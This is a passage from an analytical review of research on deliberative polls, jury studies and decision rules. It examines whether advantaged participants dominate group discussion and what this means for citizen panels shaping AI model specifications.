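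D would also stay near zero if nobody changed their mind, but participants did change theirs. On average, a person moved by 0.203 per issue, about four-fifths of a step on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Some of these changes cancelled out, so the average opinion in a poll shifted by 0.092.

The proportion of advantaged members in a group made little difference. Luskin and colleagues estimated that the average D would lie between −0.014 and +0.013 whether the less advantaged made up a fifth or four-fifths of each group. This is somewhat reassuring for a panel on AI with only one or two highly paid professionals, although the researchers did not study technical expertise as an advantage.

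### Does a near-zero average mean that people weighed the arguments?

Luskin and colleagues draw a larger conclusion from these figures by distinguishing two ways in which discussion can change opinions. One is social dynamics, in which people seek approval, avoid disagreement and pay less attention to unassertive or low-status members. The other is weighing the merits, in which people respond to arguments and evidence. If social dynamics caused most of the change, groups should usually become more uniform, more extreme and closer to the views of their advantaged members. If people were mostly weighing the merits, the researchers expect each of these shifts to happen about half the time.

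In the polls, 59.5% of pairs became more uniform, though the spread of opinion fell by only 0.013 on average. Only 45.4% moved towards the nearer extreme, and fewer than half moved towards the advantaged members. Luskin and colleagues infer that participants were mainly weighing the merits.

The figure of one half, however, is an assumption that depends on the effects of inattention and social inequality roughly balancing, which the researchers call "the safest guess". On a subject that most people know little about, inattention might have a much stronger effect than inequality, and D would then usually be positive even after careful discussion. AI could easily be such a subject, so a D of zero in a discussion of AI would not necessarily indicate good deliberation.

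A small departure from one half in either direction is also consistent with the theory. A figure slightly below one half suggests that discussion corrected the effects of inequality, and one slightly above suggests that it corrected inattention. Only a large excess of opinion domination would be clear evidence against the polls.

An even split could also arise if the small-group discussions hardly mattered. Participants in a deliberative poll read briefing material and hear experts answer questions. Suppose the experts persuade every group to support a proposal a little more. D will be positive in groups whose advantaged members started out more supportive than the rest, and negative in groups where they were less supportive. If both kinds of group are equally common, half the pairs will show opinion domination even though no participant influenced another. Kim also suggests that briefing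 material and expert sessions may help explain why articulate participants did not consistently sway the others.

The average D does not show how far individual groups moved. The absolute value of D is the distance a group's average moved. Whole polls shifted by an average of 0.092, about six times the largest average D. Individual groups must typically have moved at least about as far as whole polls did, because movements in opposite directions cancel out in a poll's total. In nearly half the pairs, the group moved towards its advantaged members, and the figures do not show which of those groups deferred and which heard a good argument. A developer who relies on a single group gets that group's movement rather than the average across 397 groups.

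Luskin and colleagues also looked separately at the advantaged and less advantaged members of each group. On average, each side moved towards the other, and the advantaged moved slightly further when sex, education and income were each considered alone. The researchers interpret this as each side influencing the other, but random variation in survey answers would produce the same pattern. If the men in a group happen to give unusually high answers on the first questionnaire and the women unusually low ones, their averages will tend to be closer together on the second, even if nobody has spoken.

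This drift can be strong. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) examines two forums that Meta held with Stanford, one in 2022 on safety in virtual worlds and the 2023 forum on generative AI. Control groups answered the same questionnaires without taking part. The researchers scored how strongly people with high or low starting opinions moved back towards the average. In 2023, the median score was 0.564 for participants and 0.526 for the controls. Completely random answers would score about 0.71. Most of the apparent softening therefore occurred without any discussion. Random variation of this kind largely cancels out in D, so it does not explain the near-zero average, but it weakens the evidence that the two sides persuaded each other.

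James Fishkin, one of the article's authors, created deliberative polling, so its findings need confirmation from researchers with no stake in the method, which the public replication data make possible. The authors also acknowledge that a group may behave similarly on every issue, but their estimates of uncertainty cluster the pairs by issue, not by group. The estimated averages may therefore be less precise than they appear, though they are still small.

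### Who talked, and whether it helped them

A group's final position does not show who spoke most. Siu examined both in five American polls with 1,474 participants in 99 groups. Men and women did not differ significantly in speaking time, words spoken or number of statements. In the poll on health care and education, nonwhite participants spoke for an average of 20 minutes each and white participants for 13. People with higher incomes spoke for longer but less often, although this result comes from only one poll.

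On average, close to half the groups moved towards the opinions of privileged participants, but the share that moved towards participants with at least a four-year degree ranged from 44.8% in one poll to 71.4% in another. With about twenty groups per poll, chance could produce differences this large. Still, the average does not rule out that educated participants had special influence in the poll with the highest figure.

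Siu also tested whether participants moved towards the opinions of those who talked most. None of the five estimates was statistically significant, and only two were in that direction. The test covered two of the five polls, because the transcripts of the other three did not identify individual speakers. It found no sign that talkative people were more persuasive, but it could have missed a modest effect.

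Participants shared the talking less equally in the online event that Kim studied, held in May 2021 on a platform with an automated moderator. The 664 young Americans met in groups of about ten and discussed electoral reform on the first day, then a proposed Civilian Climate Corps and economic inequality on the second. The average participant spoke for 208 seconds on the first day and 241 seconds on the second.

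After allowing for race and education, Kim found that men spoke 34% longer than women on the first day and 54% longer on the second. White participants spoke 22% and 27% longer than other participants. People who already had a degree spoke 30% and 54% longer than undergraduates. Participants with less education than the undergraduates were more likely to stay silent on the first day, but those who spoke on the second day spoke 26% longer than the undergraduates.

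The statistical model treats each second of speech much like a separate event, which makes these gaps look more precise than they are. But men also took 27% and 33% more turns, so the difference does not depend on one measure. Sex, race and education together explained only about 2% to 3% of the variation in speaking time, so an organiser could balance a group on all three and still have one person who talks far more than the others.

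Despite the unequal talk, Kim found opinion domination in 48.0% to 57.8% of pairs across eleven definitions of advantage. The table compares the main results with those from the earlier polls. Where it gives two figures for Kim, the second uses a higher educational threshold.

| Advantage | Average D in Luskin and colleagues | Groups moving towards the advantaged in Siu | Pairs moving towards the advantaged in Kim |
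|---|---|---|---|
| Being male | +0.008 | 51.5% | 55.4% |
| More education | −0.013 | 54.2% | 48.0%; 50.6% |
| Higher income | Almost zero | 52.6% | Not measured |
| Being white | Not measured | 48.4% | 52.0% |
| Several advantages together | −0.015 (sex, education, income) | Not reported | 54.0%; 57.8% (sex, race, education) |

The first two columns of results are not independent, because Siu's five polls appear to be among the 21 that Luskin and colleagues analysed. Their results for education still point in different directions, perhaps partly because the two analyses used different sets of polls and different education thresholds. Siu counted people with a four-year degree as advantaged, whereas Luskin and colleagues divided each poll's participants at the median level of education.

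Kim concludes that about half the pairs showed opinion domination, in line with the earlier results. The figure for men deserves a closer look. Of 448 pairs, 248 moved towards the men's starting opinions. If each pair were an independent coin toss, the expected number would be 224, and 248 is about 2.3 standard errors above it. Chance would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, roughly once in forty attempts. For one category of educated men, the count was 249 out of 441, or 2.7 standard errors above half. (The printed table swaps the percentages for the two categories of educated men.)

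Neither result is conclusive. The same groups discussed several issues, so the pairs are not independent and the true uncertainty is greater. One or two high figures are also unsurprising among eleven overlapping definitions, and neither result would be significant at the usual 5% level after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. A small pull towards men's opinions remains possible, and the counts don't show how far the groups moved.

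Kim then tested whether the most expressive quarter of each group, whatever their social background, influenced the other members. The measure of expressiveness combined speaking time, number of turns, number of reasoned arguments and sophistication of language. If the expressive members exerted pressure, participants who disagreed with them should have moved closer to their opinions. The general effect was significant for only two of eight proposals. Participants moved towards the expressive members on ranked-choice voting but away from them on whether vulnerable communities should set the climate corps' priorities.

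People with less education moved more than the undergraduates towards the expressive members' views on a wealth tax and regional minimum pay, but less on funding the climate corps. Averaging these results would make the less educated look unaffected, when they may have deferred on some subjects and resisted on others. Most participants came from colleges and universities that helped to recruit them, so the results may not apply to the general public.

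### What persuasive speakers said

If status does not reliably explain who changes whose opinion, the content of the discussion might. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, analysed 264 people in 15 groups from one of the polls Siu had included, a 2004 poll on issues in the US presidential primaries. Participants could hear but not see one another. Nearly 90% of the 821 statements addressed to a particular person gave some reason, compared with 69% of the 1,511 addressed to the group.

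Westwood counted how many reasoned statements each participant received from people more liberal or more conservative than they were. On all four issues tested, people who received more statements from liberals moved further in a liberal direction, by 0.21 to 0.34 points per statement on a five-point scale. Statements from conservatives were associated with smaller conservative shifts, of 0.06 to 0.10 points, on three of the issues. Gains in factual knowledge did not predict changes of opinion.

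Statements from highly educated speakers were no more persuasive than others, which counts against the idea that participants simply deferred to education. The voice-only format may have contributed to this by hiding some signs of status, so the result might not hold in person. The analysis also does not establish that the reasons persuaded people. It counted only statements that gave a reason, so being singled out for a reply may have mattered more than the reason itself. Better-justified statements were not significantly more persuasive than poorly justified ones, though some kinds were too rare for a firm comparison.

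Liberals outnumbered conservatives in the sample, and Westwood thinks this helps explain why liberal statements had more effect. If so, an argument's success depended partly on how many people were already inclined to accept it. A minority in a group discussing an AI specification could face the same disadvantage even if its members argued just as well as the majority.

Goyal and colleagues analyzed what people said at the event Kim had studied, rather than who they were. They used language models to rate 6,232 statements for support of the proposal, use of examples or anecdotes, and novelty. Judging support was difficult even for people, as four human raters agreed unanimously on only 37.5% of 40 test statements. In 94% of comparisons, the model's rating was at least as close to the view of three raters as the fourth rater's rating was.

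Changes in a room's opinions closely tracked the balance of support in the statements made there. If statements in one room were neutral on average and those in another were halfway between neutral and supportive, Goyal and colleagues' estimates imply that average support would rise by 0.8 points more in the second room, on a scale from 0 to 10. People who said nothing about the proposal also moved toward the statements they heard, by about three-quarters as much. The relationship was stronger in rooms where people gave more examples and anecdotes, while new ideas made no detectable difference. Stories seem to have helped in these rooms, although critics such as Young worry that listeners discount arguments told as stories.

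This finding suggests how people who speak more could have more influence even if listeners don't defer to them. Goyal and colleagues averaged over statements, so a person who spoke ten times counted ten times as much as a person who spoke once. If a group follows the balance of its members' statements, and men speak more, men's opinions have an advantage. The advantage appears only when men and women hold different views, which could be why Kim's figure for men is only slightly above half.

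The causal direction is uncertain, however. The briefing material might have persuaded people before the discussion, leading them to speak for a proposal and to support it on the final questionnaire. Looking only at silent members reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because they received the same briefing.

Goyal and colleagues also propose a measure of opinion mixing, which is how much participants change places in the order from least to most supportive. For any two people, the researchers check whether the one who was more supportive before the event is still more supportive afterwards. The measure, Kendall's τ, is:

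τ = (share of pairs of people who keep their order) − (share who reverse it)

If everyone's support rises by the same amount, τ is 1, and it falls as more pairs of people change order in their level of support. In Meta's 2023 forum on generative AI, the median τ across 44 questions was 0.327 for the 1,529 participants and 0.385 for the 1,094 controls. This means about 34% of pairs changed order after deliberating, compared with about 31% without deliberating. Participants changed order more than controls on 41 of the 44 questions, and on 69 of the 71 questions in the 2022 forum.

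The researchers suggest that the extra mixing reflects genuine reconsideration, since a uniform drift would leave everyone in the same order. Conversational dominance could also cause it. τ is calculated across the whole forum, which had 792 small groups. If one forceful person in each group pulled the others towards a different opinion, the order of participants across the forum would change. Goyal and colleagues left demographic questions out of their analysis, so their results do not show whether advantaged members led the changes.

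Random seating provides stronger evidence that participants influence one another. In June 2010, AmericaSpeaks, an organisation that ran large public meetings, brought nearly 3,000 people to town halls in nineteen US cities to discuss the federal budget. It assigned them at random to tables of about ten, where a moderator encouraged everyone to speak. Because the seating was random, researchers could estimate how the views at a table affected each person there.

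People moved in a conservative direction at more conservative tables and in a liberal direction at more liberal ones. Liberals, moderates and conservatives all showed this effect, and committed participants did not become especially extreme when they sat with like-minded people. People at the same table also changed their opinions on particular policies in similar ways that their general ideology did not explain. A 2007 event on health care in California produced the same pattern.

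Participants answered the final surveys privately, so they were less likely to be just pretending to agree, but the results do not show whether arguments or personal standing changed their minds. The results do show that the random makeup of a group affects what its participants conclude. An AI developer can average out much of this effect by consulting many randomly composed groups instead of just one.

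### From private answers to written rules

All of these results depend on questionnaires that participants answered individually. In the group discussing whether a model may answer questions about drug doses, a lawyer might argue at length for allowing it. In a deliberative poll, a member who stayed silent can still record their opposition afterwards, and their answer counts as much as the lawyer's. If the group has to write the rule together, that member must object aloud, suggest other wording and persuade the rest to accept it, so the lawyer can shape the text without changing anyone's mind.

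D would not detect this. It compares answers to questions that the organisers wrote before the discussion, so it does not show who chose the words of a rule, which exceptions the group forgot or whose objection was never written down. Luskin and colleagues expect more opinion domination when a group has to reach a collective decision, and they attribute their results partly to deliberative polls not requiring one.

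The evidence therefore applies best when a developer uses the poll answers directly. For example, a poll could ask how strongly people agree that an AI agent should get the user's approval before making a payment. The average answer from many groups is unlikely to reflect a large, consistent pull towards the views of men or the well educated. The evidence gives much less support to a rule that one group drafted.

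None of these analyses calculated D for a discussion of AI. The polls in Luskin and colleagues ended in 2009, and the participants in Kim's event discussed elections, climate and the economy. Meta's 2023 forum could help fill the gap, because Stanford collected opinions before and after the discussions and reported results by demographic group. But participants could attend up to four sessions, and the platform assigned them to rooms at random each time, so a researcher calculating D would have to decide which of a participant's groups to credit with a change of opinion.

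## What juries show when the group must agree on one answer

A jury resembles an assembly drafting a rule because its members discuss the same material and must settle on a single answer. In the jury research with the best data, verdicts also had to be unanimous, so any juror could block one. If a veto is enough to protect jurors whom the others tend to ignore, those jurors' views should count as much as anyone else's in these verdicts.

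### The Chicago mock juries

Systematic research on American juries began with the Chicago Jury Project in the 1950s. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) describes how one branch surveyed judges and lawyers and interviewed former jurors. Another branch turned to mock juries after the taping of several real deliberations in a federal court in 1955 drew strong protest. The project chose its mock jurors from the official jury rolls, so a court could have called any of them.

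*Representation through Participation* (Cornwell and Hans, 2011) summarises the results on social status that Strodtbeck, James and Hawkins published in 1957, along with related papers from the project. Some jurors participated far more than others, and the most active tended to be upper-class men in high-status occupations. Men and people with high-status jobs were also more likely to become foreman, the juror who presides over the discussion, and other jurors tended to rate them as more competent.

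Status theory predicts all of this, but the results concern talk and reputation, not influence over the verdict. The findings on sex may also depend on the type of trial. An early review, *Jury Research in America*, notes that the original experiments used a civil case and that an attempt to repeat them with a criminal one led to conflicting reports.

### What real jurors reported

Cornwell and Hans examined whether the old pattern had survived, using questionnaires from 2,189 jurors on 302 felony juries in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C., in 2000 and 2001. After the trial, jurors rated their own participation from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("a great deal").

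Jurors with no more than a high-school education still rated their participation 0.23 points lower than those with postgraduate education did, and those who had attended college without getting a degree rated theirs 0.26 points lower. Jurors in the highest income bracket rated themselves almost a quarter of a point above those in the lowest, although the evidence for this was weaker. Men's and women's ratings did not differ in general, except in Los Angeles, mainly because Asian American women there averaged 4.66 and Asian American men 5.65.

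Black jurors rated their participation about 0.4 points higher than white jurors did, or roughly a third of a standard deviation, after adjustments for sex, age and education. The gap was wider when the defendant was Black, but it also appeared when the defendant was not. Hispanic jurors' ratings were similar to white jurors' ratings.

The number of allies mattered too. A white juror who began alone had a predicted rating of 5.8, compared with 5.2 for one who began in agreement with all eleven others. Black jurors did not hold back in this way when many others agreed with them. White jurors who took a small share of the discussion may therefore sometimes have been happy to let an ally speak.

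These ratings are a poor substitute for recordings. Shares of speaking time must add up to 100%, but nearly 85% of jurors placed themselves in one of the top three categories. Jurors may also differ in what they mean by "a great deal", and Cornwell and Hans acknowledge that some social groups may value appearing outspoken more than others do. If so, part of the difference between Black and white jurors could reflect how they described themselves. The ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with how much influence jurors thought they had, but the same jurors reported both. The correlation with the actual length of the deliberations was only 0.21.

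The lack of a general difference between the sexes is especially uncertain because Cornwell and Hans cite Rose and colleagues, who analysed tapes of real civil juries in Arizona and found that men spoke more than women. The results might differ because women judged their own participation by a different standard, or because the criminal juries really were more equal.

### Opinions and verdicts in 449 mock juries

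To find out whether participation affects the result, researchers need to know what jurors wanted before they met. In *The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues (2024) had this information for 2,694 people on 449 six-person mock juries. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman originally ran the experiment in Phoenix to study why damages awards vary so much. They assigned people to juries at random, so the number of jurors of colour varied by chance. Jurors of colour, meaning everyone who identified with a racial or ethnic minority, made up 15% of the sample.

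Each jury considered one of fifteen cases in which a company had harmed someone. One plaintiff was a disabled man whose wheelchair lift had malfunctioned, and another was a driver whose car a train had hit at a crossing. The jurors learned that the company was liable and had to decide how severely to punish it. The experiment had four stages:

1. Each juror privately recorded a preferred punishment, either in dollars or as a severity rating from 0 to 8.
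2. The jury discussed that scale for up to 30 minutes and gave a unanimous verdict or declared itself unable to agree.
3. Each juror privately recorded a preference on the other scale.
4. The jury discussed the second scale and tried to reach another verdict.

Before any discussion, jurors of colour gave severity ratings about a tenth of the scale higher than white jurors did, after adjustments for age, sex, education and income. The difference in dollar preferences was smaller and less certain. If jurors of colour influenced the others, more diverse juries should have become more punitive.

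The table converts both scales to run from 0 to 1. Its estimates come from the appendix by Karpowitz and colleagues and adjust for the jury's initial opinions. For private preferences, the table compares jurors who sat with five white people to jurors who sat with at least two people of colour. For verdicts, it compares all-white juries to juries with at least two members of colour.

| Outcome | How much lower the punishment was in all-white company | Standard error |
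|---|---|---|
| Private rating, after discussing dollars | 0.077 | 0.021 |
| Private dollar preference, after discussing ratings | 0.040 | 0.021 |
| First verdict, as a rating | −0.017 | 0.025 |
| First verdict, in dollars | 0.036 | 0.060 |
| Second verdict, as a rating | 0.132 | 0.042 |
| Second verdict, in dollars | 0.016 | 0.047 |

Jurors' private opinions were harsher when more people of colour were in the room. This was true of both white jurors and jurors of colour, and it was clearest for ratings. The jurors recorded these opinions on a scale the group had not yet discussed, so they were not just repeating the agreed verdict.

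Three of the four verdicts showed no clear difference by the jury's racial makeup. Karpowitz and colleagues conclude that private opinions moved but that verdicts did not depend consistently on racial makeup. The exception was the second verdict on ratings. Serving on a more diverse jury had just raised those members' private ratings, and the verdict rose as well. The change in private ratings may therefore have affected the group's answer in that half of the experiment.

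The lack of a clear difference in the other verdicts does not show unequal influence either. If every juror had equal influence, replacing two of six white jurors with people of colour would raise the average starting rating by only about 0.03, or 3% of the scale. With standard errors between 0.025 and 0.060, the experiment could easily miss an effect of that size on a verdict. There were also six times as many private opinions as verdicts, so a change in opinions was easier to detect.

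It is also unclear why white jurors changed their minds. In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, Sommers (2006) had mock juries consider the trial of a Black defendant. White people on racially mixed juries mentioned more facts from the case and made fewer errors than those on all-white juries. They were also more lenient towards the defendant even before the discussion began. The presence of Black jurors may have made them more careful, regardless of what the Black jurors argued. In the Phoenix juries, too, the group's racial makeup still mattered after Karpowitz and colleagues controlled for how many other jurors wanted harsher punishment.

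Sommers's mixed and all-white juries reached similar final decisions, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Diversity leads to more thorough group decision-making, study finds* (2006). But with only 29 juries, he could have detected only a large difference in verdicts. *Racial diversity and group decision‐making in a mock jury experiment* (Hakstian, Evett and colleagues, 2022) used a similar design with 30 juries and a civil case about discrimination in a shop. Its conclusions about how broadly and accurately diverse juries discuss a case differed somewhat from Sommers's, so the benefits of diversity for discussion may not generalize.

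### What happened to jurors who disagreed

A comparison of dissenters gives stronger evidence of unequal influence in the Phoenix experiment. Karpowitz and colleagues counted a juror as a dissenter if their starting preference was at least 1.5 points from the average of the others. Both scales had nine steps. For each person of colour who dissented on an otherwise white jury, they measured how much further the verdict was from the dissenter's preference than from the others' average. They did the same for white dissenters on all-white juries.

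A lone dissenter of any race usually ends up further from the verdict than the majority does. The JOP Blog's *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?* reports that this gap was about 50% larger for dissenters of colour.

For example, suppose five jurors begin with an average rating of 4 and the sixth wants a 7. If the dissenter is white, the group settles on 4.9. That verdict is 2.1 points from the dissenter's rating and 0.9 from the others' average, so the gap between the two distances is 1.2. If the dissenter is a person of colour, the gap is 50% larger, at 1.8, which makes the verdict 4.6. The dissenter of colour has moved the group by 0.6 points and the white dissenter by 0.9, although both asked for the same rating.

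Dissenters of colour were more likely than white dissenters to want harsh punishment, a position juries might be less willing to accept. The researchers therefore matched each of them with white dissenters who differed from their juries by the same amount and in the same direction. The disadvantage remained about as large. It also appeared when two jurors disagreed with the other four.

Class could still partly explain why dissenters of colour had less influence. About 47% of them had low incomes, compared with 29% of white dissenters, and 31% had no more than a high-school education, compared with 21%. Karpowitz and colleagues point out that similar differences existed among jurors who did not dissent, so dissenters of colour were not unusually poor for their group. But other jurors may still have given their views less weight because of signs of class as well as race.

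White dissenters may also have been more persuasive in private. Jurors became more punitive by 0.034 on the 0–1 scale when one white colleague had started with a harsher preference than theirs, compared with 0.005 when that colleague was a person of colour. These estimates are imprecise, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Two harsher colleagues had similar estimated effects whether they were white (0.057) or people of colour (0.052), though only the effect of the white pair was statistically significant.

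To judge whether everyone had a fair chance to shape a rule, organisers should therefore look closely at people whose initial views were far from the group's. An average across all participants includes many who already agreed with the majority and had no concessions to win from it.

### A reanalysis by an AI agent

In June 2026, *[Replication] Minds, Not Votes* (2026) challenged one part of these results. An AI agent called comradeS, running on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote this reanalysis and submitted it to the Agentic Journal of Political Science, which has no human editor or reviewers. According to the journal's *Review process*, an AI editor checks replications without outside reviewers. The journal listed the paper as "with editor", meaning the AI editor had not yet made a decision. comradeS also wrote all twenty of the recent papers on the journal's front page.

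The challenge concerns how certain the private-opinion results are. Six people who have just agreed on a verdict tend to give similar answers afterwards, so they provide less information than six strangers. Researchers correct for this by clustering the standard errors by jury, which usually makes them larger. Karpowitz and colleagues label the standard errors in their tables as clustered, but the agent comradeS reports that the statistical software R did not apply the clustering instruction in their code and gave no warning, leaving the standard errors too small.

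After the correction, the difference between sitting with five white jurors and sitting with at least two jurors of colour was still significant (p-values from 0.005 to 0.042). The difference between sitting with one juror of colour and sitting with at least two was no longer significant (p-values of 0.121 and 0.172).

The appendix figures make this plausible. In one of its main models, the two differences are 0.056 and 0.034, each with a standard error of about 0.015. If clustering made the standard errors 50% larger, the larger difference would still be about 2.5 standard errors from zero, but the smaller would be only 1.5. That large an increase in the standard errors would not be surprising for people who had just spent up to half an hour reaching agreement.

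The finer distinction is best treated as doubtful until a statistician settles it by running the published data and code, which are available to anyone. Nothing important for an AI specification depends on that distinction. comradeS reproduced all 158 figures in the paper's three main tables and also found that dissenters of colour had less influence.

### Speaking less and being heard less

Dissenters of colour might have had less influence because they spoke less or because others paid less attention to what they said. Elder, Karpowitz and Mendelberg (2025) investigated this in *Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups*, using recordings of the same experiment. They had usable transcripts from 407 juries. In 147 of these they could usually identify the speaker, which gave them speech from 767 people.

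White jurors spoke 141 more words each than jurors of colour in the first discussion, a gap equal to 39% of what each juror would have said if all had spoken equally. They also spoke earlier, and their last turn came about four turns closer to the end. They named more of the possible punishments, including the one they had privately chosen. These differences remained after adjusting for jurors' starting preferences, so unusual opinions alone do not explain why jurors of colour spoke less.

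This seems to conflict with what Black jurors reported in Cornwell and Hans's questionnaires. Elder and colleagues counted words, while Cornwell and Hans asked jurors to judge their own participation. The juries also differed. Only 3% of the mock jurors were Black and 6% were Hispanic, too few for Elder and colleagues to analyse every minority separately. Most mock jurors were white, whereas about half the members of a typical jury in Cornwell and Hans's data belonged to a minority. The transcripts therefore provide little evidence about how much Black jurors speak on a diverse jury.

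Elder and colleagues measured reception by counting how often other jurors mentioned a person's privately recorded preference, whether they supported the figure or opposed it. On average, others mentioned the preferences of white jurors and jurors of colour about equally often. But when preferences were far from the middle of the group, others continued to discuss those of white jurors and paid less attention to those of jurors of colour.

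Jurors of colour appear to have been disadvantaged in two ways. They spoke less in general, and when they disagreed with the group, it discussed their position less. The evidence for the second disadvantage is weaker because some dissenters of colour may not have shared their preferred figure, and other people are unlikely to discuss a figure nobody has proposed. The researchers did not adjust for this. They had predicted a racial gap among dissenters but had not specified this exact analysis in advance.

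About 60% of juries chose the rating they had mentioned most, and 80% came within one point of it. However, a group that is about to agree on 5 tends to repeat that number, so the mentions may result from the agreement as well as lead to it.

An experiment with scripted messages gives clearer evidence that people who speak equally may not have equal influence. Elder and colleagues describe work by Salerno, Peter-Hagene and Jay, who showed participants messages that supposedly came from other mock jurors. A lone holdout made the same arguments with the same anger under different identities, and lost influence when participants believed the holdout was a woman or Black, but not when they believed the holdout was a man or white.

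The transcripts also suggest that a group loses some ways of describing an issue when some members speak less. Although jurors of colour and white jurors discussed much the same topics, jurors of colour more often used words about suffering and fairness, while white jurors more often used legal terms from the case materials, such as "reckless disregard". In a drafting session, this difference could favour the wording of people who readily use the language of the briefing documents.

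### The person who presides

The Phoenix juries chose their own forepersons. If they had chosen at random, each member would have had about a 17% chance of being picked. Instead, 18% of white jurors became forepersons, compared with only 7% of jurors of colour. This gap explained some, but not all, of the racial difference in who spoke first and last.

Race is probably not the only characteristic that affects who becomes foreperson. An article in The Jury Expert, a trade publication, reviews research in which forepersons were better educated and had higher socioeconomic status than other jurors. Cornwell and Hans cite findings that forepersons participate more and that other jurors see them as more influential. They could not examine this in their own juries because of problems with the data.

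A group may therefore give its most important speaking role to someone who already had an advantage. That person then has a legitimate reason to begin the discussion and sum up at the end. The same could happen in a citizens' assembly when a table picks its own chair or spokesperson, and the person who reports the table's conclusions also has some control over their wording.

Elder and colleagues found no significant racial difference in how often the Phoenix forepersons mentioned each juror's preference. Whatever advantage the role gave seems to have come from who held it, rather than from forepersons selectively promoting white jurors' preferences.

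The racial gap in speaking was not significantly smaller on juries with at least two people of colour than on juries with one. The racial gap in how often the whole group mentioned a person's preference shrank almost to zero on the more diverse juries, but the data were too limited to tell whether this was more than chance. Only ten of the 407 juries had three or more members of colour, so the experiment does not show what happens when people of colour form a majority.

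### From a verdict to a rule for an AI model

Deciding how harshly to punish a company resembles writing an AI specification more than deciding a defendant's guilt does. Jurors have to weigh harm, responsibility and fairness, and no further fact would reveal the correct punishment rating. But the Phoenix jurors received a judge's instructions and were told the company was liable before they began. Citizens discussing a model's behaviour may first have to decide whether there is a problem, who is responsible for it and which values should matter. Someone who dominates that discussion has more opportunities to affect the outcome than a juror choosing a number.

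The form of the answer also affects how easily a group can compromise. Jurors who want ratings of 4 and 7 can settle on 5, so a dissenter may gain something even after losing the argument. Compromise is harder for people who disagree about whether a model may answer questions about drug doses. They can add an exception or require a warning, but a member whose proposals receive little discussion could have no effect on the final text.

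An assembly may offer better conditions for equal influence than the Phoenix juries did. The typical jury spent 27 minutes on its two decisions and had no trained facilitator. An assembly may meet for several days, which gives quieter members time to gain confidence and others time to learn what those members know. But the requirement for unanimity may have limited the inequality in Phoenix. Elder and colleagues cite experiments in which it reduced status differences when low-status members were a minority, so a majority vote might have left the jurors of colour with even less influence.

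The racial results may not hold in other countries or even in America today. The Phoenix sessions took place between 1999 and 2001, and 86% of participants in the transcript data were white. Elder and colleagues cite later research in which Black Americans still adjusted their answers to an interviewer's race about as much as in earlier decades, but answering an interviewer is different from arguing with five strangers. In another country, language, caste or region might affect who is listened to more than race does. An organiser there would need to compare dissenters by those traits to learn whether the same disadvantage exists.

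## Choosing the groups, the task and the decision rule

The Phoenix juries all had to decide unanimously, and their members were randomly assigned. An organiser of a discussion of an AI specification can choose both the decision rule and the mix of people at each table. Karpowitz and colleagues tested these two choices together in their 2012 experiment on women and men.

### Numbers of women and the decision rule

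The researchers recruited 470 students and residents in two American communities and formed 94 groups of five. They randomly assigned each group a number of women, from zero to five, and a decision rule, either majority or unanimity. Members learned that they would later earn money at an unspecified task, and had to choose the "most just" way to share the earnings. The options ranged from everyone keeping their own earnings to splitting the total equally. The groups talked for 25 minutes on average, without an active moderator, and then voted by secret ballot.

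If men and women spoke equally, each person's average floor share would be 20%. The table shows the actual averages in the mixed groups.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

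Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke about three-fifths as much as each of the men. Under unanimity, she spoke nearly as much as they did. In groups with four women, the lone man spoke slightly less than each woman under majority rule, but far more under unanimity.

Karpowitz and colleagues explain this pattern by the expectations that each rule creates. A group has a reason to hear everyone if any member can block a decision, but if a majority is enough, it can ignore the rest. Unanimity therefore encourages whichever sex is in the minority to speak. Lone women had been speaking too little, so this brought them closer to an equal share, while lone men had not and ended with more than an equal share. The researchers suggest that women in the minority may take unanimity as a request to contribute something, and men as a request to contribute as much as they can.

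Nobody measured what members thought the rule required of them, so this explanation is a conjecture. The researchers also conclude that unanimity helped lone men and lone women about equally, but the evidence for this is weak. Unanimity raised the average share of lone women by 4.9 percentage points and that of lone men by 10.6. With only 35 such people in the experiment, the statistical test could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

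Groups with three women and majority rule did not fit the prediction. Women were in the majority, yet the gap between the sexes was as large as in groups with only one woman. Karpowitz and colleagues say this may be chance, or women may need a large majority before being in the majority helps them. They advise organisers to use unanimity when men outnumber women and majority rule when women are a large majority.

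Organisers can follow this advice only if they control the seating. If they instead seat people at random, in groups of five, from a pool that is half women, about five tables in eight will have two or three women. Averaging the gaps in the table above, weighted by how often each mix would occur, men speak about 6 percentage points more than women under either rule. Changing only the decision rule would therefore move the inequality from some tables to others without reducing the average.

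After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. People who talked more received more votes. The researchers' model predicts nearly 80% more votes for someone whose share of the talking was 10 percentage points higher. Where men outnumbered women, a woman came top or tied for top in 13% of groups under majority rule and 25% under unanimity. If every member had been equally likely to come top, the figure would have been a little below 30%. Where women outnumbered men, the figures were 73% under majority rule and 53% under unanimity, compared with about 70% if chances had been equal. Each percentage comes from only 15 to 17 groups, so the difference between 13% and 25% is two groups.

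Karpowitz and colleagues estimate that speaking time accounted for 59% of the effect that numbers and the decision rule had on the gap in votes. But the experiment did not randomly assign speaking time, so members' existing standing may explain both their speaking time and the votes.

Each mix of women and men under each rule had only six to ten groups. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which test for an effect only in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. Their main finding, that the effect of adding women depends on the decision rule, would still be significant in a two-tailed test with the group as the unit of analysis (p is about 0.02), but would narrowly miss significance with the individual as the unit (p is about 0.08).

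All participants were non-Hispanic white, because the researchers expected race to interact with sex and could not recruit enough groups to study both. A unanimous decision rule may not protect other minorities as well as it protected lone women. In the Phoenix juries, white jurors spoke more than jurors of colour even though every verdict had to be unanimous.

The pattern seems to extend beyond the laboratory. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, the researchers report almost the same result from American school boards, where women spoke less than their numbers would predict when men outnumbered them. The board members were not randomly assigned, but they were making real decisions about schools.

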